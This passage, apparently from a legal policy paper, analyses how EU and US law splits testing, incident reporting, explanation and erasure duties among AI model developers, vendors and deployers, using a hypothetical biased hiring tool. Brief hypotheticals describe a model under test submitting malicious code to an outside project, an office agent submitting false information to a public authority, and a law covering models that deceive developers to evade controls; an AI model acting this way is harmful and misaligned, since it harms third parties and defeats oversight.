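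All the companies involved have duties relevant to this problem. The first vendor must manage the foreseeable risks of its own system, which arguably include effects on other systems if it knows that they use its scores. But because it declared the update in advance, it probably does not need a new conformity assessment. The ward system's vendor must make its product as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. Under Article 72 of the Act, it must also analyse, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems as part of its monitoring after the sale. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a test of the combination. However, the vendor would do this analysis only once its system was in use, and it may have no contract with the first vendor and no way of knowing that the scores have changed.

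The hospital's duty on input data is also relevant, because the risk scores are input to the ward system. But the hospital may not control scores that a vendor's software produces, and checking that data are representative does not test whether alarms still come in time. The assessment of fundamental rights does not cover this case, because it applies to the uses on the Act's list, not to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

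Arguably, the hospital has built a new system by connecting the four and has put it into service under its own name. That would make the hospital the provider of the combined system, with a duty to test it. Schnurr, however, finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the organisation that connects their products. As the Act stands, no company is clearly required to test the four systems together before the update takes effect. Medical device law may add further duties, and the AI Act's requirements for AI in such devices do not start until August 2028.

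The hospital is best placed to run the test because only it has all four systems. It could run past patients' records through the old and new versions of the first system, pass both sets of scores to a copy of the ward system, and count how many alarms would have come later with the new version. It would need advance notice of the update from the first system's vendor and a test copy of the ward system from that system's vendor.

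### Dividing the tests for the hiring tool

The EU Court of Justice asks which party helped determine each processing operation. One could divide the tests for the hiring tool similarly, so that each company tests what it decides. D would check whether its model associates age with outdated skills. V would test the ranking for age and sex bias, including for warehouse jobs if it markets the tool for them. E would compare shortlisting rates among its own applicants. It would also have a recruiter read a random sample of low-ranked applications, without seeing the scores, to find suitable people the tool had passed over.

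Under this division, D and E have to do more than the AI Act clearly requires of them, but no company has to test something it cannot see. The weakness is that every company can pass its own test and the tool can still discriminate when E uses it.

Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but older applicants score on average 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) lower than equally qualified younger applicants. V expects employers to use a cut-off that half of the younger applicants reach. About 42% of older applicants reach it too, which is 84% of the younger group's rate, so the tool passes V's 80% test. But E gets far more applications than it can read, and sets a cut-off that only 5% of younger applicants reach. About 3.3% of older applicants reach it, which is 65% of the younger group's rate. The tool now fails V's test, although nobody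 has changed it. E may not notice, because its numbers are too small to show the difference reliably.

The failure results from combining V's scores with E's cut-off. V could have found it by testing several cut-offs, and E could have told V where its recruiters stop reading. If the law treated scoring and shortlisting as separate operations, each company could say that it had tested its own. If the law treated them as one operation that both companies shape, both would have to make sure that someone tested the result. The data protection cases offer no general method for choosing between these descriptions, so a regulator that applied their approach to safety testing would have to decide in advance which steps count as one operation.

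The division of testing also has to work when the model changes. If D replaces the model behind its interface with a newer version, V's test results may be out of date the same day, and E's soon after. V can repeat its tests only if D announces the change, and E can watch for a shift in its shortlists only if V tells E about it.

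## Who must report an incident, and to whom

Testing before a sale will miss some faults, so regulators also rely on companies to report what goes wrong afterwards. Suppose that in March 2028, once the high-risk rules apply, the rejected applicant complains to E. A recruiter reads the file, sees that the applicant met every requirement, and then finds several other good candidates over the age of fifty near the bottom of the list. Neither V nor D has noticed anything.

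### When a bad ranking becomes a serious incident

A *serious incident* under the AI Act is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly causes harm of certain kinds:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Discrimination against job applicants can be a breach of fundamental rights rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives an example close to E's case. A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain. In this example, the employer's own decision does not break the causal link between the system and the breach. The Commission does not appear to have finished this guidance. The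 Latvian central bank's page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which takes account of the July 2026 amendments, still lists it as a draft.

The draft guidance would limit reports about fundamental rights to infringements that significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale", because the European Commission wants to spare authorities many reports that call for no action. One wrongly rejected applicant would therefore not be enough to require a report, but a tool that regularly marks down older people could be. E probably has too few applicants to tell an isolated error from a regular pattern, and V can combine all its customers' figures only if they send them.

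E also has a duty with a lower threshold. A deployer must inform the provider or distributor, and the authority, when it has reason to think that using the system may present a risk of the kind the Act covers, including risks to fundamental rights (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*). E does not have to show that large-scale harm has occurred. This is the more realistic reason for a single employer with a handful of suspicious files to send a notice.

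V might reply that E caused the problem by using an office recruitment tool to fill warehouse jobs. The draft guidance excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected user errors, but it covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a vendor of recruitment software should expect an employer to recruit for more than one kind of job.

### From the employer to the authority

Suppose E concludes on Monday 6 March that it has found a serious incident. It must immediately inform V, and then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If V does not answer within another 24 hours, E takes over V's reporting duties, but it would struggle to explain the model because it cannot inspect it.

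If V hears from E on 7 March, its own deadline is 22 March. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report as soon as it has established that a causal link exists or is reasonably likely, with an outer limit of 15 days. That period starts when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer learns of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. The sensible reading is that E's knowledge starts the 15 days only if E has taken over from V, since V could otherwise lose days before anyone told it about the incident.

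V might have only until 9 March, because the limit is two days for a widespread infringement. That includes the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three EU countries at once, if it harms people's collective interests. A biased tool on sale across the EU could well meet that description, but it is unclear whether equal treatment in hiring counts as a collective interest, because the draft guidance's examples are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions.

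After reporting, V must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must not alter the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The draft guidance gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples. V therefore cannot retrain the tool on the evening of E's call without telling the authorities first. But this restriction applies to V as the provider of the high-risk system, so if D replaces the model behind its interface the following week, it might destroy the same evidence without breaking the rule.

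The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of V's report. It must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. The national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident.

V normally reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added an exception for companies that make both the model and the system. If D had built the hiring tool itself, it would report to the Commission's AI Office, which would forward the information to the country where D or its representative is based. E would presumably still notify its national authority, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the provider's group. If E were in Latvia and D's representative in Ireland, D's report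 would go to the Irish authority and E's notice to the Latvian one.

None of this helps an applicant rejected in December 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of Article 73, whereas Latvijas Banka gives 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses. The dates differ because the Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not Article 73, which is in another chapter. Article 73 has no high-risk systems to cover until those rules apply, so in practice reporting for the listed uses starts on the later date. The transitional exemption for tools already on the market also seems to include incident reporting, because none of the Act applies to those tools until their design changes significantly. V would then have nothing to report under Article 73 if it first sold its tool in 2027.

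An incident can also go unreported when it is unclear who the provider is. If E has retrained the tool, V and E may each expect the other to report. The 24-hour rule applies when a provider does not answer, but not when it answers promptly and denies being the provider.

### The separate duty for systemic-risk models

Providers of systemic-risk models already have their own duty to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a separate template for these reports, and that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

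The Act does not set a deadline in days for these providers, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does. Its deadlines for a first report start when the company learns that its model was involved and largely match those in Article 73.

| Event | Provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | Provider of a systemic-risk model (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
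| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, a company must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signatories agree to tell the companies that build on their models how to report incidents to them, but those companies are not required to use this channel.

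### Where the information stops

D's model is below the systemic-risk threshold, so D has no duty to report incidents. Meyers and colleagues point out that this remains true even if a system built on such a model causes deaths. They suggest that legislators may have wanted to spare smaller model providers the burden of monitoring their customers' products, and to leave reporting to companies that can better tell whether the model or the system was at fault.

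That reasoning works if the fault is in V's fine-tuning, but less well if D's training text linked age with outdated skills. In that case, V may find nothing wrong with its own examples. Suppose two other vendors have built hiring tools on D's model and each has received one odd complaint. D is the only company that deals with all three vendors, but the Act does not require any of them to inform D. If D learns of the pattern anyway, it does not have to warn the other vendors. Even a systemic-risk provider would not have to warn them, because it must report only to the authorities. Meyers and colleagues find this particularly troubling when an incident reveals a weakness that other products built on the same model may share.

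V's main legal means of getting D to cooperate is the written agreement that Article 25 requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. Schnurr finds no other duty on companies in the chain to cooperate in an incident investigation. The contract V and D signed before the incident therefore largely determines whether D must answer V's questions in March 2028, and how fast. If V bought access through a cloud host, it may have no contract with D.

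Even if D is willing, it may have to do some work first. V must keep its tool's automatic records, or logs, but only those under its control. Schnurr notes that V typically has no access to the logs D generates when the tool sends an application to D's computers. V can see what it sent and what came back, but if the answers changed in February, D's logs may be the only evidence of which model version produced them.

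If a customer builds a product on F's model for a purpose that is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and neither the product nor the model is in a top tier, the only reporting duty under the Act comes from the EU's general rules on product surveillance. The product's provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that the product presents a risk.

For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights rules. So at the hospital with four connected systems, if the ward system raises its alarm too late and a patient dies, the vendor reports the death under medical device law.

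### The data breach rule

Under the GDPR, reports of a data breach go in the other direction, from supplier to customer. Suppose V stores E's applications as a processor, and a fault lets another employer read them. Article 33 requires V to tell E without undue delay, whatever the size of the breach. E must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires E to tell the applicants as well. Under the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification, the controller, here E, counts as aware once the processor has informed it, so any delay by V does not count towards E's 72 hours.

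In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only for high-risk breaches. The proposal would not change the order of reporting.

The GDPR rule has one clear advantage over the AI Act's, which is that it requires every processor, however small, to pass the news on. That includes D if it handles the applications for V. But the rule covers only breaches of security, such as lost, altered or exposed data. E's biased shortlist is not a breach in this sense, because the tool processed the applications as E intended. The rule also works only if the supplier knows something has happened. A processor can often detect an intrusion in its own systems, but D cannot see a bad hiring decision at E. A similar rule for AI would need to require reporting in both directions.

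### California and New York

The two best-known American laws require only the developer to report incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to *frontier developers*, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. These developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

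The definition is much narrower than the EU's. It covers physical injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined in this law as a risk that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

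New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The state planned a new oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

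Neither law would apply to the hiring tool, because D's model is far too small, V and E are not frontier developers, and age discrimination is not a critical safety incident. Both laws suit dangers that start with the model and that its developer is likely to discover first. California also lets members of the public report to the same office, so a deployer that saw a critical safety incident could report it without waiting for the developer.

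### Accidents during tests and internal use

An incident can also happen before a model reaches any customer. Suppose an outside evaluator tests a developer's model for hacking skills, with internet access on and safeguards off. During the test, the model submits malicious code to an unrelated software project. The project's maintainer notices and rejects the code, so no harm results.

Control is split in this hypothetical case much as in the hiring example. The evaluator chose the test conditions, the developer trained the model, and the maintainer had no part in either. Explaining the event requires separating the effect of the test conditions from the model's own tendencies, which the evaluator could do by repeating the test with the safeguards on. Anyone who deploys the model would want to know the result, and a notice that only reported the event would not include it.

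The EU's definition of a serious incident would probably not cover this case, because it requires actual harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the term "hazard" for an event that could have led to harm, and the AI Act has no deadline for reporting hazards. California's definition would probably not cover this case either, since nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer.

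Reports can come late even when only one company is involved. Suppose a developer uses its own AI agent for office work, and the agent submits false information through a public authority's website. Nobody at the company checks the agent's work until two months later.

The company is both developer and user, so better information sharing between companies would not have shortened the delay. The deadlines described above would not have helped much either. The 72-hour or 15-day period starts only when a company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, so it may never start if the company doesn't look at what its system does.

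### Duplicate reports and missed ones

Businesses complain that one event can produce several reports. If ten employers notice the age bias, each notifies V and its authority, and V files its own report, so the authorities receive eleven reports about one fault. If the incident also involves a data breach, the GDPR requires another notification, to a different authority and on a different schedule. The European Commission has promised to explain how these duties interact. The Act already removes some of the overlap, since Article 73 requires companies that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, as many banks do, to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

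Too many reports can do harm, because an authority that must act on each within seven days has less time for the important ones, and a company busy with forms has fewer people looking for the fault. Still, an authority can combine duplicate reports if they name the same tool and version, whereas it can't use information that nobody reported. Duplicates are therefore a good reason to adopt a common form and a single place to file it, but a weak reason to exempt a company that may have information the others lack.

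Meyers and colleagues accept that one company should have the main responsibility before a system is sold, so that companies don't repeat each other's work. After the sale, they want every company in the chain to share what the others need to resolve an incident. They also propose a shared incident database, and Schnurr cites aviation and cybersecurity as examples to follow. Their paper defends the exemption for smaller models less firmly than one might expect, given that Amazon and Microsoft, which both supply models to other companies, were among those that gave it support or input.

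To close the gap around D, V could send D a copy of any report that may concern the model. D would have to keep the relevant logs, answer V's questions and warn other customers if the fault lies in the model itself. V would remain the company that reports to the authority, so D would not have to file full reports about products it has never seen. This would add a few messages per incident. The main difficulty is that a warning about a security weakness also helps attackers. Schnurr suggests that suppliers share such sensitive details with the authorities or a trusted third party instead of every customer.

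## Who must answer to the people affected

Incident reports go to companies and authorities, so the rejected applicant may never hear of them. Suppose the applicant asks E to do five things: say whether AI ranked the application, show the applicant the data, explain the low rank, have a person review the decision, and erase the data. E is the obvious company to ask, because it received the application and sent the rejection, but it can't do all five alone.

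The table assumes that E is the controller for the ranking, that V is its processor, and that the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

| Request | Who must answer under the GDPR | Who must answer under the AI Act | Who has the information or the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI used? | E, if the decision was fully automated | E | E |
| What data are there? | E; also V or D for data they use for their own purposes | No one | E for the application; V and perhaps D for logs and scores |
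| Why was the rank so low? | E, if the decision was fully automated | E | Mostly V, partly D |
| Can a person review it? | E, if the decision was fully automated | No one | E |
| Can the data be erased? | E; also V or D for data they use for their own purposes | No one | E for the application; V or D for a model trained on it |

The AI Act's duties to give notice and an explanation cover only high-risk systems, so in practice they start in December 2027. The transitional exemption for tools already on the market probably covers these duties too. If so, an applicant ranked by an exempt tool can rely only on the GDPR.

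### Notice and access

The GDPR requires a controller to tell people about fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. If a recruiter decides with the tool's help, that duty may not apply. The AI Act's notice duty is broader, because a deployer must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. E needs nothing from V or D to give this notice, though it may not know that its recruiters have started using a general assistant to compare applicants.

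E must also give the applicant a copy of their personal data. It can't refuse on the grounds that the files are on V's servers, since V holds them on E's behalf and must help E respond. The applicant can ask who received the data, and in a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the CJEU held that a person can generally insist on the recipients' names. This may be how the applicant first learns that V exists.

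### Rights against each joint controller

Under Article 26(3) of the GDPR, people can exercise their rights against each joint controller, whatever the controllers have agreed between themselves. Suppose E and V developed a version of the tool together and jointly control its use, and their arrangement makes V responsible for all requests. If the applicant writes to E, E must get the information from V and reply, normally within a month, and can't just refer the applicant to V. The arrangement may name a contact point, but the applicant does not have to use it.

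The rule covers only the operations that the companies control jointly, and the company an applicant chooses may not know the answer. An industry body told the ICO that joint control could delay responses to access requests because the arrangements are complex. That is plausible, but applicants would probably wait even longer if they first had to work out which company to ask.

The rule may not help the applicant with the ordinary version of the tool. If V is only E's processor, the applicant has these rights against E, and V must assist E. For any use that V controls separately, such as training its next model, the applicant has to write to V as well. The applicant can therefore choose whom to ask only if E and V are joint controllers, which the companies often dispute.

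### SCHUFA and the score that was already a decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

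Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, rejecting the implication in SCHUFA's answer that only the lender could have made such a decision. The calculation was plainly automated, and the score affected the woman significantly because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

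The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would have made no decision and so would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but generally could not because it lacked the information. Treating the score itself as the decision places the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information.

It also makes scoring of this kind unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

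According to a comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), it is less clear that a score can be a decision, and the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. The CJEU did not specify how often a client must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

### What SCHUFA implies for the ranking tool

Suppose E receives 1,000 applications and its recruiters read only the 100 that the tool ranks highest. The ranking determines the outcome for the other 900 applicants, and E could hardly claim that a person decided. The GDPR gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of automated decision-making. If the recruiters read all 1,000 files and often pick people from far down the list, the ranking is probably not a decision. The case is harder if they open every file but almost never depart from the tool's order. SCHUFA suggests that a recruiter's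 formal approval would not be enough to make the decision a human one. Only E's records can show how often its recruiters disagree with the tool.

It is less clear that V would have to answer for the decision. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), by the law firm Bristows, the judgment extended Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. But SCHUFA was a controller, and the duties to explain and to offer human review fall on controllers. If V ranks E's applicants strictly on E's instructions, the ranking is E's automated decision, even though V's software produced it. E then has the duties while V has the information, which is similar to the gap the CJEU wanted to close. However, V as a processor must help E as its controller, whereas SCHUFA had no such duty to the bank.

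V would look much more like SCHUFA if it kept a profile of each candidate and sold the resulting score to many employers. It would then decide how to evaluate people for its own purposes, and an applicant could demand an explanation from V directly. D is further removed from the hiring decision. One could argue that V's ranking draws strongly on the output of D's model, but D would first have to be a controller for that output, and the judgment does not address a chain of three companies.

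If the ranking is an automated decision, E needs one of the exceptions. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated sifting to draw up a shortlist. With 1,000 applications, E has a weaker case that automated sifting is necessary.

### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, she received information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. Dun & Bradstreet argued that it could withhold the rest as trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled against the company, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling considered the information sufficient, and she sued again.

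In the second case, an expert advised the Vienna court that the applicant needed the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. The expert would also have given her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check the result. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) instead requires the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, however complex the system is. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because most people could not use either to contest the decision.

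The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This suits the hiring tool, because nobody has to interpret billions of weights. V could rerun the application with a graduation year of 2009 instead of 1984. If the applicant moved from 870th place to 60th, they would learn that their graduation year had greatly affected their ranking.

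It would also be strong evidence of age discrimination, so E and V have little incentive to run the test. The test works only on the version of the model that produced the original rank, which D may have since replaced. V could instead ask the model to state its reasons, but a language model can give plausible reasons that had little to do with its score. Such an explanation would not meet the requirement to describe what the system actually did.

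The CJEU ruled that a controller can't refuse a person access to information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. The controller must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore found an Austrian provision that generally excluded access to trade secrets incompatible with the GDPR.

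Dun & Bradstreet held its own secrets, but E would need V's. If V refuses to tell E how the tool weighs applications, E can't pass that information on. The authority can still get it, because the GDPR allows the authority to demand what it needs from processors as well as controllers. That power would cover D if D handles the applications, but perhaps not otherwise.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

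Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer only. The right covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

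Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so the applicant would not have to prove that E's recruiters drew strongly on the ranking. But E could perhaps comply by saying that the tool ranked the applications, that recruiters read the first 100, and that the applicant came 870th. That would explain the tool's role but not why it gave the applicant that rank. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly matters for decisions in which people played a real part.

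Article 86 names only the deployer, so the applicant knows whom to ask. But it gives the applicant no way to question V if E's answer is poor because V told E little. E must rely on its contract with V and on the instructions V has to supply with a high-risk system. If E and V were joint controllers, the GDPR would let the applicant ask V the same question, as long as the decision was fully automated.

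### A second look by a person

When an exception based on a contract or consent permits a fully automated decision, the controller must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. E can do this because it can reopen the application and invite the applicant to an interview. If a court held that V was the decision-maker, as SCHUFA was, V would also have to arrange a review. V could correct the score, but E would still have to decide whether to act on the corrected score.

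The AI Act does not give the applicant a right to a review, although high-risk systems must be open to human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe how the Act splits this task between provider and deployer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system. Laux and Ruschemeier object that over-reliance occurs at the deployer, and that its causes include how the work is organised as well as how the system is designed. V can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop E from giving a recruiter thirty seconds per file. To make a review useful, E should choose someone who has enough time and reads the application before seeing its rank.

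### Erasing one person from a model

Ranking an application does not change the model's weights, so in the simplest case the applicant's data are only in files and logs. E can delete its copies and instruct V to do the same, but E may keep what it needs to defend against a legal claim. The applicant may also want E to keep the data, since the application, the score and the logs would be evidence in a discrimination case. The GDPR allows people to ask a controller to store data they need for a claim but not otherwise use the data.

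Erasure is hard if V or D trained a model on the application. Each training example slightly changes a very large number of weights, and other examples then change the same weights again. No particular part of the model corresponds to this application, and deleting the original file doesn't change the model. The law may not require more than deleting the file if nobody could realistically extract the applicant's data from the model, because such a model may be anonymous under the EDPB's test. If the model does contain the applicant's data, the three companies have quite different options.

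V can return to D's base model and repeat the fine-tuning without the application. In the earlier example, V's fine-tuning took only 1/15,000 of the computing D used to train the base model, so V could collect requests and retrain every few months. V would have to test each new version for bias again, because the rankings may shift.

**D** can't realistically retrain a base model for one person. It can delete the person's data from its training set so that the next model doesn't learn from it, and meanwhile filter out answers that mention the person. A filter hides the data but leaves it in the weights. D can also try *unlearning*, which is further training intended to remove the influence of particular data. Its success is hard to verify because a model that no longer reveals a detail when asked one question may still reveal it when asked another. If D has published the weights, none of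 these measures changes the copies that other companies have downloaded.

E can't change either model. If E gave V the application for V's own training, E must tell V about the erasure unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. E can also refuse to let V train on future applications, which protects people better than any later attempt to remove their data.

### Colorado's replacement law

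Colorado adopted a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed it to 30 June 2026, but it never took effect. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the governor signed a much narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, so an applicant rejected in December 2026 has no rights under either version.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. To count as material influence, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people. A ranking that recruiters use is therefore covered even if they make the final choice, so an applicant doesn't need an argument like the one in SCHUFA. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules, which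 start on the same day as Colorado's, cover only systems that make a decision without human involvement.

In Colorado, E must answer to the applicant, and V must give E documents on the tool's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data, and tell E about significant updates. E must announce that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of a rejection, E must describe the tool's role and explain how to request more information, including the developer's name and the sources of the data. The applicant can then have false data corrected, but not the score itself. The applicant can also request a review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision and doesn't defer to the tool by default, but E must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute gives no right to have data erased from a model.

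The statute protects trade secrets more strongly than the GDPR does. E may withhold them from the applicant if it says it is doing so, and the statute does not require E to submit them to an authority that would weigh the applicant's interest.

As the maker of a component, D is a developer if it designed or marketed the component for such decisions, but not if someone built it into the tool without D's actual knowledge. A seller of general-purpose models could easily fall outside the law. Byte Back (2026) reports that draft rules the Attorney General published in August would require V to make reasonable efforts to obtain the required documentation from an earlier developer and pass it on. That would help E only if D counts as a developer and so has documentation to provide.

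The proposed rules would also make E bear more of the risk of missing information. The statute requires E to give details such as the tool's version and data sources only as far as V has supplied them. But *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, warns that an employer would break the proposed rules if it could not give the principal reasons for an adverse result. A tool whose vendor can't produce those reasons would be unusable for hiring in Colorado. The proposed rules could therefore help applicants more than a right against V would, since vendors that kept the reasons secret would lose customers.

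The rules were not final in late October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Attorney General had promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

Applicants can't sue under the new law itself, which only the Attorney General can enforce. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he considers correction possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Applicants can still sue E or V under existing discrimination law. The court must then decide each company's share of the fault, and V is liable only if E used the tool in a way V had intended, marketed or agreed to. The companies generally can't reverse that division in their contract, because the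 statute voids terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct.

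## What contracts between the companies can settle

E can't explain a low rank without V's help, and V may need records that only D has. Much of this help depends on contracts. The companies can agree on who runs which test, who drafts the reply to an applicant, how fast D must answer a question and who pays for a repair. If D breaks the agreement, V can claim compensation or leave.

A contract doesn't bind outsiders, so E and V can't use one to take away an applicant's rights or to stop a regulator from investigating. They also can't make E a processor by calling it one, because that status depends on the facts. But E and V can give outsiders additional rights. For example, the Covington lawyers Shepherd and Cooper explain in *Navigating the increasing complexity of controller-to-controller terms* (2026) that the EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad let the people whose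 data is sent enforce some of the terms, although they never signed the contract.

Provider status under the AI Act also depends on what a company does, and the Act lets companies reallocate a provider's duties by contract only when one of them rebrands a system. A staffing agency that sells V's tool under its own name could therefore leave the testing and paperwork with V. But Article 25 also ends V's status as provider of the rebranded tool, so an authority that found the documentation missing might still pursue the agency and leave it to recover its costs from V.

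### The arrangement between joint controllers

If E and V jointly control the ranking, Article 26 of the GDPR requires them to agree how to divide a controller's duties. These duties include informing people, handling their requests, carrying out impact assessments where necessary and following the rules on sending data abroad. Shepherd and Cooper add that the EDPB advises joint controllers to settle who will deal with the authorities, for instance after a data breach. E could inform applicants when it advertises the job, V could prepare the reasons for each score, and E could send those reasons to applicants.

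If V is only E's processor, Article 28 sets minimum terms for their contract. Separate controllers usually don't need a contract, although many promise to cooperate and to warn each other of breaches.

Many companies resist being called joint controllers because the label brings additional duties and each joint controller can be liable for the whole damage. Their contracts often declare them separate controllers, but that does not settle the matter if the facts indicate joint control. When negotiators can't agree, they sometimes write two sets of terms, one for separate control and one for joint control. This is more useful than only denying joint control, because the companies already have a division of work if a court later finds it. But an applicant will write to the companies long before any court rules, so both sets of terms should at least name the same company to reply.

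### The supplier agreement under the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The July 2026 amendments, included in the European Commission's online text, explicitly added AI models to this list, removing any doubt that D is covered. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that V needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

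The duty falls on both companies, so D can't decline to make an agreement. But the Act doesn't list minimum contents for that agreement, though it now does for the help that an earlier provider owes after a handover. In Schnurr's reading, the two companies can't waive the duty, but they can decide how D will help, as long as that help enables V to comply. D should supply at least whatever V needs to comply and can't reasonably find out by itself.

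D may also refuse requests that aren't necessary for a particular duty, such as checking for bias or keeping records. A request for everything D knows about its model's weaknesses would be too broad. Schnurr suggests that V should be able to ask for more information about components that have more influence on the finished system's risks. By that measure, D would owe V far more information than a supplier whose program converts CVs between file formats would. Limiting requests to what is necessary protects suppliers with thousands of customers, and it also protects V, whose urgent question might otherwise wait behind many speculative ones.

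A company that offers tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence doesn't need an agreement. This exception doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so if D publishes its model under such a licence and V downloads it, the two must still agree in writing on the help V will get. This will be awkward in practice, because D may not know who has downloaded the model, and an ordinary licence permits use without promising any assistance. If F's fine-tuned version is so specialised that it no longer counts as general-purpose, F can use the exception. V would then have a right to an agreement with D but not with F, which made the latest changes to the model.

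The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, and the Act requires it to offer them free of charge. In June 2026 Schnurr still described the terms as a possibility, and proposed that they match each kind of information with a suitable way of sharing it. The standard clauses for data transfers are much stricter, since companies generally can't change anything except the annexes. A small vendor gains more from a fixed text, because it doesn't have to win each clause in negotiation. A fixed text for AI would be harder to write, though, because a cloud host, a seller of training data and a model developer can't all give the same help.

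### Direct agreements or a chain

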